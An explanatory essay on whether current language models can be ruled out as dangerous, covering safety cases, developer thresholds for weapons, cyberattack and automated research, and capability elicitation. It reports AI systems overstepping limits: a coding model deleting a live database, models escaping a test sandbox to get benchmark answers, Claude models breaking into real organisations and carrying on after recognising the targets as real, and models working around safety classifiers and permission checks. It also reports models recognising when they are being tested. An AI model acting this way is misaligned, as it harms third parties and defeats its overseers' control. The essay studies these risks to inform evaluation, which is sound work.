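# Can Current Large Language Models Be Ruled Out as Dangerous?

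## What would it mean to rule out a language model as dangerous?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do programs that write software or operate a computer with little supervision. Developers, governments and outside researchers now ask whether each new model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its operators' control. Ruling out such a danger means showing that its probability is below a stated level.

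### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in which a model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. Repeating this step can produce whole essays and computer programs.

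The model computes the probabilities using its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the others. A leading model has billions or trillions of weights, and nobody writes them by hand. In pre-training, a program feeds the network text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

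Good prediction takes more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin point out that completing "The square root of 4 is" calls for some arithmetic, and that naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* calls for a fact about Virginia Woolf. Training favours whatever internal machinery lowers the prediction error, and abilities arrive as by-products. (Whether the training objective also limits those abilities is a separate dispute.)

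Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Next they use reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely if people preferred it or if a program confirmed that it was correct, as in mathematics and code. Many recent models also learn to produce intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before the answer. All this later training changes the weights, whereas a prompt changes only the text that the model works from. The same weights can still do noticeably more with one prompt than with another, so a tester who uses only the weaker prompt will underestimate what the model can do.

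A model by itself only outputs text. It becomes an agent when developers wrap it in "scaffolding", software that reads the output, carries out any command in it (run this code, open that web page), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. By repeating this loop, the agent can complete a long task. The survey distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters.

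Engineers build an aircraft's control system to a specification and can check the finished system against it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models have no such specification, and that their developers discover what a model can do after training it. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore needs its own evidence.

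### Capability, propensity and opportunity

*Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes a familiar kind of accident. A programmer connects a coding model to their employer's live database and stops checking its output. The model gets stuck and deletes the database, though nobody intended any harm.

The deletion depended on three things. The model could write a working deletion command (capability), it tended to delete things when stuck, although nobody had asked it to (propensity), and its connection gave it permission to delete (opportunity). The database would have survived if the model had been too weak to write the command correctly, had tended to stop and ask the programmer when stuck, or had been given read-only access.

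The International AI Safety Report uses the same division for loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also uses it, listing "affordances" alongside capabilities and propensities. These affordances include tools and the level of human oversight, as well as the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model.

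Evidence about one of these factors is often useless for judging another. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with ample resources and the best efforts to draw the ability out, and a propensity as what it tends to do in real use. Testers who want to show that the coding model *could not* delete the database must therefore try hard to make it do so, on a disposable copy, with good prompts, good tools and further training on the task. Showing that it *would not* requires watching a great many ordinary sessions in which it gets stuck, since the behavior may appear only once in ten thousand. Opportunity depends mostly on the surrounding software, so an engineer inspects the permissions and a hired attacker tries to get around them.

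In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments for safety in much the same way. An inability argument is that a system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it. A trustworthiness argument is that it could cause the harm but will not. They expected developers to start with inability arguments, then move to control and later trustworthiness as models grew stronger.

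In practice, capability, opportunity and propensity are connected. A model that is good at finding software flaws may gain access that nobody granted it, so growing capability weakens the argument that a model is safe because its opportunities are limited. The International AI Safety Report notes that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. How a model behaves when it recognises a test is a poor guide to its propensity elsewhere.

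In deliberate misuse, the harmful intention comes from a person. Carlini suspects that a specialist in biology could already make a dangerous pathogen, and that the world relies on such specialists having also learned why they shouldn't. A capable enough model would give that skill to someone who wants to do harm but lacks the training. The relevant propensity is then the model's tendency to comply, which the user will try hard to increase.

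### A claim with four blanks

A claim that rules out a language model as dangerous needs to specify the harm, the system, the period, and the probability threshold. "This model is safe" is too vague to support or refute. In Clymer and colleagues' testable version, the probability that a system causes a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. The catastrophe has a stated severity, such as thousands of deaths, and the system includes the other software and the people around the models.

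Much disagreement about whether models have been ruled out as dangerous comes from people meaning different things by the question. For example, the answer depends on which harm they mean. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that judgement in August. But the February report also says that several developers released models in 2025 without being able to rule out that these could help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

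The choice of system matters as much, because a finding about a bare model does not carry over to the same weights inside an agent. The European code treats versions of a model with different tools or fine-tuning as distinct. It expects a developer to update its risk report if new tools, further training or more computing power during use undermine the original reasoning.

Here are the blanks filled in twice.

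| | Easier to support | Harder to support |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A kind of misbehaviour new to this model | A catastrophe that kills thousands of people |
| System | The model as it runs in ChatGPT | Downloadable weights, with any tools or training that anyone adds |
| Period | The stretch of traffic under study | From release onwards, without end |
| Probability | Below about 0.003% of responses | Below 0.1% in total |

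The easier claim is modelled on a real one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI preregistered the hypothesis that no novel misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above roughly that rate (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They take de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, have the new model write the next reply, and audit the replies for misbehaviour. After release, they run the same measurements on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four deployments.

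Counting responses can test a claim about how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour turns up in a fraction *p* of responses, and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For *p* = 0.00003, this means about 100,000 responses without the behaviour, and a popular chatbot produces that many responses very quickly.

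The claim still depends on the auditors recognising the behaviour, and the sample left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and OpenAI's coding product. Predicting a rate before release is also much less reliable than measuring it afterwards. For one form of cheating, which the researchers call calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. They attribute this 21-fold error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

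For the harder claim, suppose the model will produce a billion responses in its lifetime. To keep the total risk to 0.1%, the risk per response can be at most about one in a trillion. By the same arithmetic, testers would need about three trillion clean responses to establish this by counting.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given bad behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. This lets them use a small test to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries. Even with this improvement, billions of tests would still be needed.

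Some responses also come from systems that the testers did not see. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team, a group hired to find ways of causing the harm, will probably not discover the best scaffolding for a task. Once the weights are public, other people can keep looking for it, and nobody can recall the model. This is a large part of the appeal of inability arguments. If a model truly lacks an ability, it lacks it in every conversation, so the argument doesn't depend on how many conversations there are.

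### Has not, could not, will not

People arguing about safety often switch between claiming that a model has done no serious harm, that it could do none, and that models like it will stay harmless. Carlini gives different but consistent answers about present harm, existential risk, and future models. He holds that language models are already harming people, and cites a lawsuit in which parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. He also wrote in November 2025 that the models of the time posed no existential risk. He said he did not know about later models, because progress might stall or might, within a few years, produce systems able to do almost anything.

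A claim that a model has caused no harm rests on incident reports, and it can be wrong because nobody traced a harm to its source. Even a complete record with no incidents covers only the combinations of capability, propensity and opportunity that have occurred. A model that has never been used outside the laboratory would have no incidents either. The record starts to provide evidence about what a model *could* do only when people with the motive and means to misuse it have tried and failed.

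A conclusion about the next model also requires an assumption about how quickly abilities grow, since a new release can change the weights, the tools and the users all at once. In an interview for HKU Bulletin's *The Threat of Harm* (2023), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin said he did not think the models of 2023 were extraordinarily dangerous in themselves, but he worried about what greater scale would bring. He also said that no benchmark exists for synthesising smallpox, and that the lack of a test is not evidence that a model lacks the ability.

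The lack of proof that a model is harmless does not show that it is dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour", a limitation that would apply even to a harmless model. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, and attributes this to the immaturity of evaluation science, expressly not to low risk. Results this weak should not change anyone's estimate of the danger much in either direction.

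Stronger evidence could come from a model's behaviour or from the computations that produce it. Lee and colleagues call these empirical and mechanistic evidence. Empirical evidence includes tests, records of real use and incidents. It is always a sample, because however many prompts testers try, users will try others. Mechanistic evidence could in principle cover prompts that nobody has tried. A developer can inspect every weight in its own model, but according to the International AI Safety Report, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, because the network represents information across many units at once. For now, most of what is known about the safety of these models comes from observing their behaviour.

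## Which dangers have developers been unable to rule out in current models?

Developers report much of this behaviour in system cards, documents that accompany new models and describe the models' results on safety tests. The companies compare these results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will add stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both published their first frameworks for such thresholds in late 2023. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has reached one.

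The table shows where their models stood in the autumn of 2026. The last row also draws on an outside assessment from that spring.

| | Demonstrated | Treated as present by precaution | Judged absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High scores on virology tests; useful help to experts | Helping someone with basic training make a known weapon | Replacing the rare specialists whom a new weapon requires |
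| Cyberattack | Break-ins at real organisations | OpenAI's "Critical" level, until OpenAI confirmed that a model had reached it | Novel offensive abilities in Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Automated AI research | Some speeding up of research inside Anthropic | Nothing | A sustained doubling of the pace of progress; replacing senior researchers |
| Unsanctioned action | Attacks on outside systems that nobody had authorised | Nothing | Running independently in spite of strong countermeasures |

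### Acting without proof

In 2025 both companies added safeguards without waiting for proof that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could substantially help people with a basic science education to obtain or make biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model, the company could not rule this out. It released Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These included tighter computer security and classifiers, which are separate programs that read conversations and block dangerous ones. In a press report that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to synthesise "something like COVID".

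Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) treats it as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was treating it as "High" as a precaution.

Both labels mean only that the tests did not rule out a novice getting close to making a weapon, not that anyone had seen it happen.

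Anthropic has since moved further from yes-or-no findings. In February 2026 it adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of a later system card, says the new version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team working on a new weapon could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

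Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which its Transparency Hub lists under that label even though it belongs to a smaller and cheaper line than Anthropic's best models. Some of the most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released on 1 September. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring a virus, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would both get past suppliers' screening and assemble into a virus, meeting every criterion for only one pathogen in ten.

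Anthropic concludes that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and says it is difficult to be fully confident either way. The tests leave a large gap, because a novice may be unable to carry out even a good plan in a laboratory. Anthropic also doubts that scores on the DNA test are good evidence of whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

The main evidence that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 comes from experts who tried to use it. They rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved them meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that proved to be guesses. The model also kept settling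 on the same design whatever they asked. Users who didn't know how to challenge it caught fewer of these mistakes and carried them forward.

Another exercise in the same system card is less reassuring. Five teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to defend crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If a model can make up for most of the missing expertise in defending crops, it is hard to rule out that it could do the same for an attacker.

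Three weeks later, Anthropic again settled on CB-1 but not CB-2 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. For Mythos 5.1, the company had listed the weaknesses it considered disqualifying as weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

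Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from another planning exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. He also doubts that this method will give warning before a model reaches the threshold.

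Mowshowitz's separate commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic narrowed the CB-2 threshold during 2026 to cover only substitution for scarce experts. He accepts that this is the main scenario but worries about ignoring others. The new wording would not cover a model that made a competent team far faster without replacing anybody.

Once a company treats an ability as present, its case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards. Anthropic considers the remaining risk from CB-1 abilities low but "still not negligible", and its safeguards have had at least one large gap. Its classifiers did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude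 AI* (2026) that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons. This is evidence of demand for such help, but it does not show how much help the scientists got.

### Cyberattack

In cybersecurity, a precautionary finding became a definite one within about two months. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical, a level above High in its framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

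OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training. After more testing, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and described it as its first model to reach the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could therefore no longer base a release on an inability argument.

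Anthropic had faced a similar choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. It held the model back from general release and gave it to selected organisations, about 150 of them according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private online forum had gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though reportedly not for hacking. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards.

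Anthropic writes of Opus 5.5 that it sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities", which is a weaker claim than finding that it cannot. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the core threats in its periodic risk reports, because the company then has no overall verdict on cyberattacks comparable to the one on biology.

Criminals and spies can do harm with models below the Critical level. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse of its generally available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company finds that AI mainly lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack, and that the invention of new exploits matters less.

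### Automated AI research

Anthropic also watches for systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. Its concerns include AI research, because a model that sped up the development of its successors would leave people less time to test each one. The company still judges this danger absent, but its evidence for that has weakened more than its evidence against other dangers.

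Developers have been unable to rule out some dangers because the tests for them have become too easy for current models. If a model fails a set of research engineering tasks, its developer has some evidence that it could not do a researcher's job. Once models score near the maximum, the test is saturated, and a slightly better model gets the same score as a vastly better one. Success on the tasks doesn't show that the model could replace a researcher, whose job includes much that no short task captures, but the developer no longer has evidence that it couldn't. Claude Mythos Preview had already saturated many of Anthropic's concrete tests in April 2026. On a test of harmful manipulation, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the danger, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because its targets were simulated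 people.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

The remaining evidence is mostly indirect. Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, and whether a model is close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. It has answered no to both for each model since, but those answers are becoming less reassuring. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on the company's measure of substitution for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

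METR, an outside organisation that specialises in evaluating AI models, examined the question with access to a good deal of Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

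Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz gives METR's central estimate as a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He strongly objects to Anthropic's decision, days later, that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold.

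He has a point, since an estimate of 1.9 with a range reaching 3 cannot rule out a doubling. But it does not establish one, and Anthropic's test also requires that the acceleration be sustained and caused by AI. The company handled its uncertainty very differently in biology, where it treated the ability as present because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help a novice make a weapon. When it lost its best tests of automated research, it continued to treat that ability as absent and reported lower confidence. One defence is that a company can directly observe the pace of its own research, whereas nobody can safely observe a novice making a weapon.

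Outside testing does not rule out these dangers either. Anthropic describes external results for Opus 5.5 as consistent with its conclusion. For that evaluation, METR (2026) had ten business days of access for capability testing and used five tasks. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Unsanctioned action

The remaining danger is that a model takes harmful action that nobody authorised. Anthropic accepts that this threat model applies to Mythos 5.1 because people rely on the model heavily, it has access to sensitive systems, and it has some ability to act on its own and conceal what it does. The company rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" before August 2026.

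METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them highly robust. The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw silently or redact their own information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

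A few months later, three organisations disclosed that models had attacked real systems during tests of their hacking ability. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the aim was to get the solutions to the benchmark OpenAI was using for the test.

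The news led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations. The earliest run dated from April. Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that there was no internet connection, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models had kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability.

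Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the most serious intrusion, taking credentials from a company and reaching a database that held several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

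On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute's testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its cyber safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, writes in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that the actions included social engineering, which means manipulating people.

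OpenAI's incident is the best evidence about capability, because its models found their own way out of an environment meant to contain them. Anthropic's models already had a way out, and then exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Their success shows how little skill it takes to break into an ordinary organisation more than it shows the limits of their own skill. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what they did. But developers must run models without those safeguards to test them, so the danger exists before any customer has access.

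The evidence about propensity is harder to interpret because the testers had told the models to attack something. Anthropic's models mostly believed that their targets were part of the exercise, and the company saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But the models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. A tendency to continue an assigned task despite an obvious warning is also a propensity, and it resembles the behaviour of the coding model that got stuck and deleted its user's database.

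These cases do not give a meaningful rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic did not report in how many of those runs Claude came across a real target. A controlled comparison is more informative. R&D World reports a simulated test by OpenAI in which safeguards monitored the models without blocking them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into decoy targets in 56% of samples, whereas the more capable Astra avoided them. Unless Astra avoided the targets because it recognised them as decoys, the result shows that a more capable model can be less inclined to overstep.

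During ordinary use inside Anthropic, the company's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish users' tasks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The true rate could be higher, since monitoring can miss cases. Anthropic did not discover the April break-in until July, after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look.

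## What does a model's failure on a test show about what it can do?

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not substitute for a leading weapons specialist, largely because experts tried to get that standard of help from it and failed. Many findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability likewise rest on testers looking for the ability and not finding it. How far such a finding holds depends on what it means for a model to be able to do something and on how well the testers looked.

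### What it means for a model to try

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They compare the model to Kevin, an imaginary man who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes when he is distracted or the room is dark, but he still has the skill. A model's results also depend on its circumstances, such as how the prompt is worded and how software splits the text into tokens and picks each new token from the model's probabilities.

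One could therefore say that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds in *some* set of circumstances. Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers use this definition, and that it is too broad. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing any addition.

The "trying" condition excludes such cases. For Harding and Sharadin, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They don't claim that a model has a will. They suggest checking whether a model is trying by changing the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the "+" sign. The model told to say 57 fails the first check. A model can also try to do a task and still get the answer wrong.

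To test whether a model has an ability, an evaluator can ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts to answer, and count the successes among the rest. If the model reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. The result is less trustworthy if only a few outputs were attempts.

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the test did not engage that ability, either because the model was doing something else or because the circumstances were bad. Refusals are the plainest example of a model doing something else. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences makes a model much less likely to attempt harmful tasks but mostly doesn't change how well it does when it attempts them. They give three reasons: this training changes the model relatively little, a small amount of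 further training easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of inability. Some testers use "helpful-only" versions of models, which have not been trained to refuse. Others, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, give models tools or make small changes to their weights and internal activity.

The analysis has trouble with a model whose safety training is so thorough that no prompt could make it attempt the task. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem and propose a fix from the literature on human abilities, which requires the model to have some action practically available to it that would accomplish the task. For safety, much then depends on who has access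 to the model. A model that never attempts the task when used through a company's interface may do so after a little fine-tuning by someone who has its weights. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a different model, but say that if very little training is enough, that is indirect evidence that the original had the ability.

### Proving presence and absence

The writer Gwern Branwen reached a similar view by experimenting with GPT-3 just after OpenAI released it. One heading in Branwen's *GPT 3* (2020) reads "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", where sampling means having the model generate answers. Branwen compares GPT-3's failures to a child's poor score on an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose.

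Several of GPT-3's published failures were caused by the prompt. Its arithmetic improved greatly when people put commas in long numbers, because the commas changed how the software split the digits into tokens. OpenAI's researchers had found that GPT-3 did worse than chance on a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With better prompts it scored over 70%, compared with 85% for the best systems of the time. GPT-3 also translated French worse after ten worked examples than after a bare two-line prompt, apparently because the examples read like a story to continue.

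Branwen's best-known targets were Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models. They had used AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a modified version of GPT-3, to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the questions that AI Dungeon had got wrong, it answered half of them correctly.

The critics had an excuse, since OpenAI had refused them access to the model. Marcus and Davis also published a fuller record, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which lists 157 tests that Summers-Stay ran for them in August 2020, all but nine under two different sampling settings. GPT-3 still failed the other half of the questions from the game. Those failures are better evidence of a real weakness because they came from the right model.

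Branwen describes a more informative failure. GPT-3 had to say whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of ones, a task called parity. It split its probability almost exactly 50:50 between the two answers, however many worked examples the prompt contained. A wrong answer alone could have been a near miss, but these probabilities showed no movement towards the right answer. A different prompt, such as one that asked for the count step by step, might still have worked.

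The first half of the maxim, that success proves the presence of an ability, holds only if the model also succeeds on questions it could not have seen before. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which GPT-4 did well on a set of cause-and-effect puzzles that it had largely memorised.

The second half is correct as a point about proof. Nobody can try every prompt, so testing a sample can't prove that none would work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities which omits the prompts and tools is a claim about only one testing configuration. Failures are still evidence, though. If a thorough search finds no prompt that works, that is a good reason to think there isn't one, even though it isn't proof.

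### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which failing a test lowers the probability that a model has an ability. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that testing would reveal the ability 70% of the time if it were there. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability, and testing would reveal it in 140 of them. The other 60 would fail the test, as would the 800 that lack the ability. So 60 of the 860 models that fail, or about 7%, would have the ability.

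If testing would reveal the ability 95% of the time, it misses only 10 of the 200, and the probability falls to 10 in 810, or about 1.2%. In general, if *q* is the probability before testing that a model has the ability, and *d* is the chance that testing would reveal the ability in a model that has it, the probability falls to *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*) if testing doesn't reveal it. This assumes that a model without the ability never passes.

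| Chance that testing would reveal the ability | Probability after a clean result, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 70% | 7% | 23% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

If a test has only a 10% chance of detecting an ability that a model has, a failure is little evidence that the model lacks it. This is the situation Branwen had in mind. With a 95% chance of detection, a failure removes most of the doubt. How much a failure shows therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of elicitation, meaning the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Someone who reports only that a model failed leaves out the most important number, which is the chance that the test would have detected the ability.

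More testing helps if it uses a different method. A second method, independent of the first and also with a 70% chance of success, would find 42 of the 60 models the first one missed and lower the probability to about 2.2%. Repeating the first method with the same prompts would miss most of those 60 again.

### How much testers miss

In the early years of large language models, simple techniques applied after the main training often raised a model's scores a great deal. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed these techniques and estimated how much more computing power developers would have needed in training to get the same improvement on the same benchmark. Most techniques matched the effect of over five times as much computing power, and some over twenty. Any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1%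 as much as the original training.

Toolformer, for instance, was a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computing power to train, on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. Asking a model to reason step by step improved results on many benchmarks as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold would have, and it required no additional training.

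These figures probably overstate how much the techniques help. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from published papers, often the ones that introduced each technique, and researchers naturally report the benchmarks on which an idea works. Many gains were also confined to one kind of task. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models, including step-by-step reasoning, so a tester in 2026 starts closer to a model's full ability than a tester in 2020 did.

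Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, and their reason for it still holds: people keep inventing such techniques after a model's release. With a buffer, protective measures begin at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous.

Some of these techniques add an ability instead of revealing one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from translation. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator brings out what it knows, whereas pasting a French dictionary into the prompt supplies some of the knowledge. The difference matters less when estimating what an attacker could do, since attackers can use dictionaries too.

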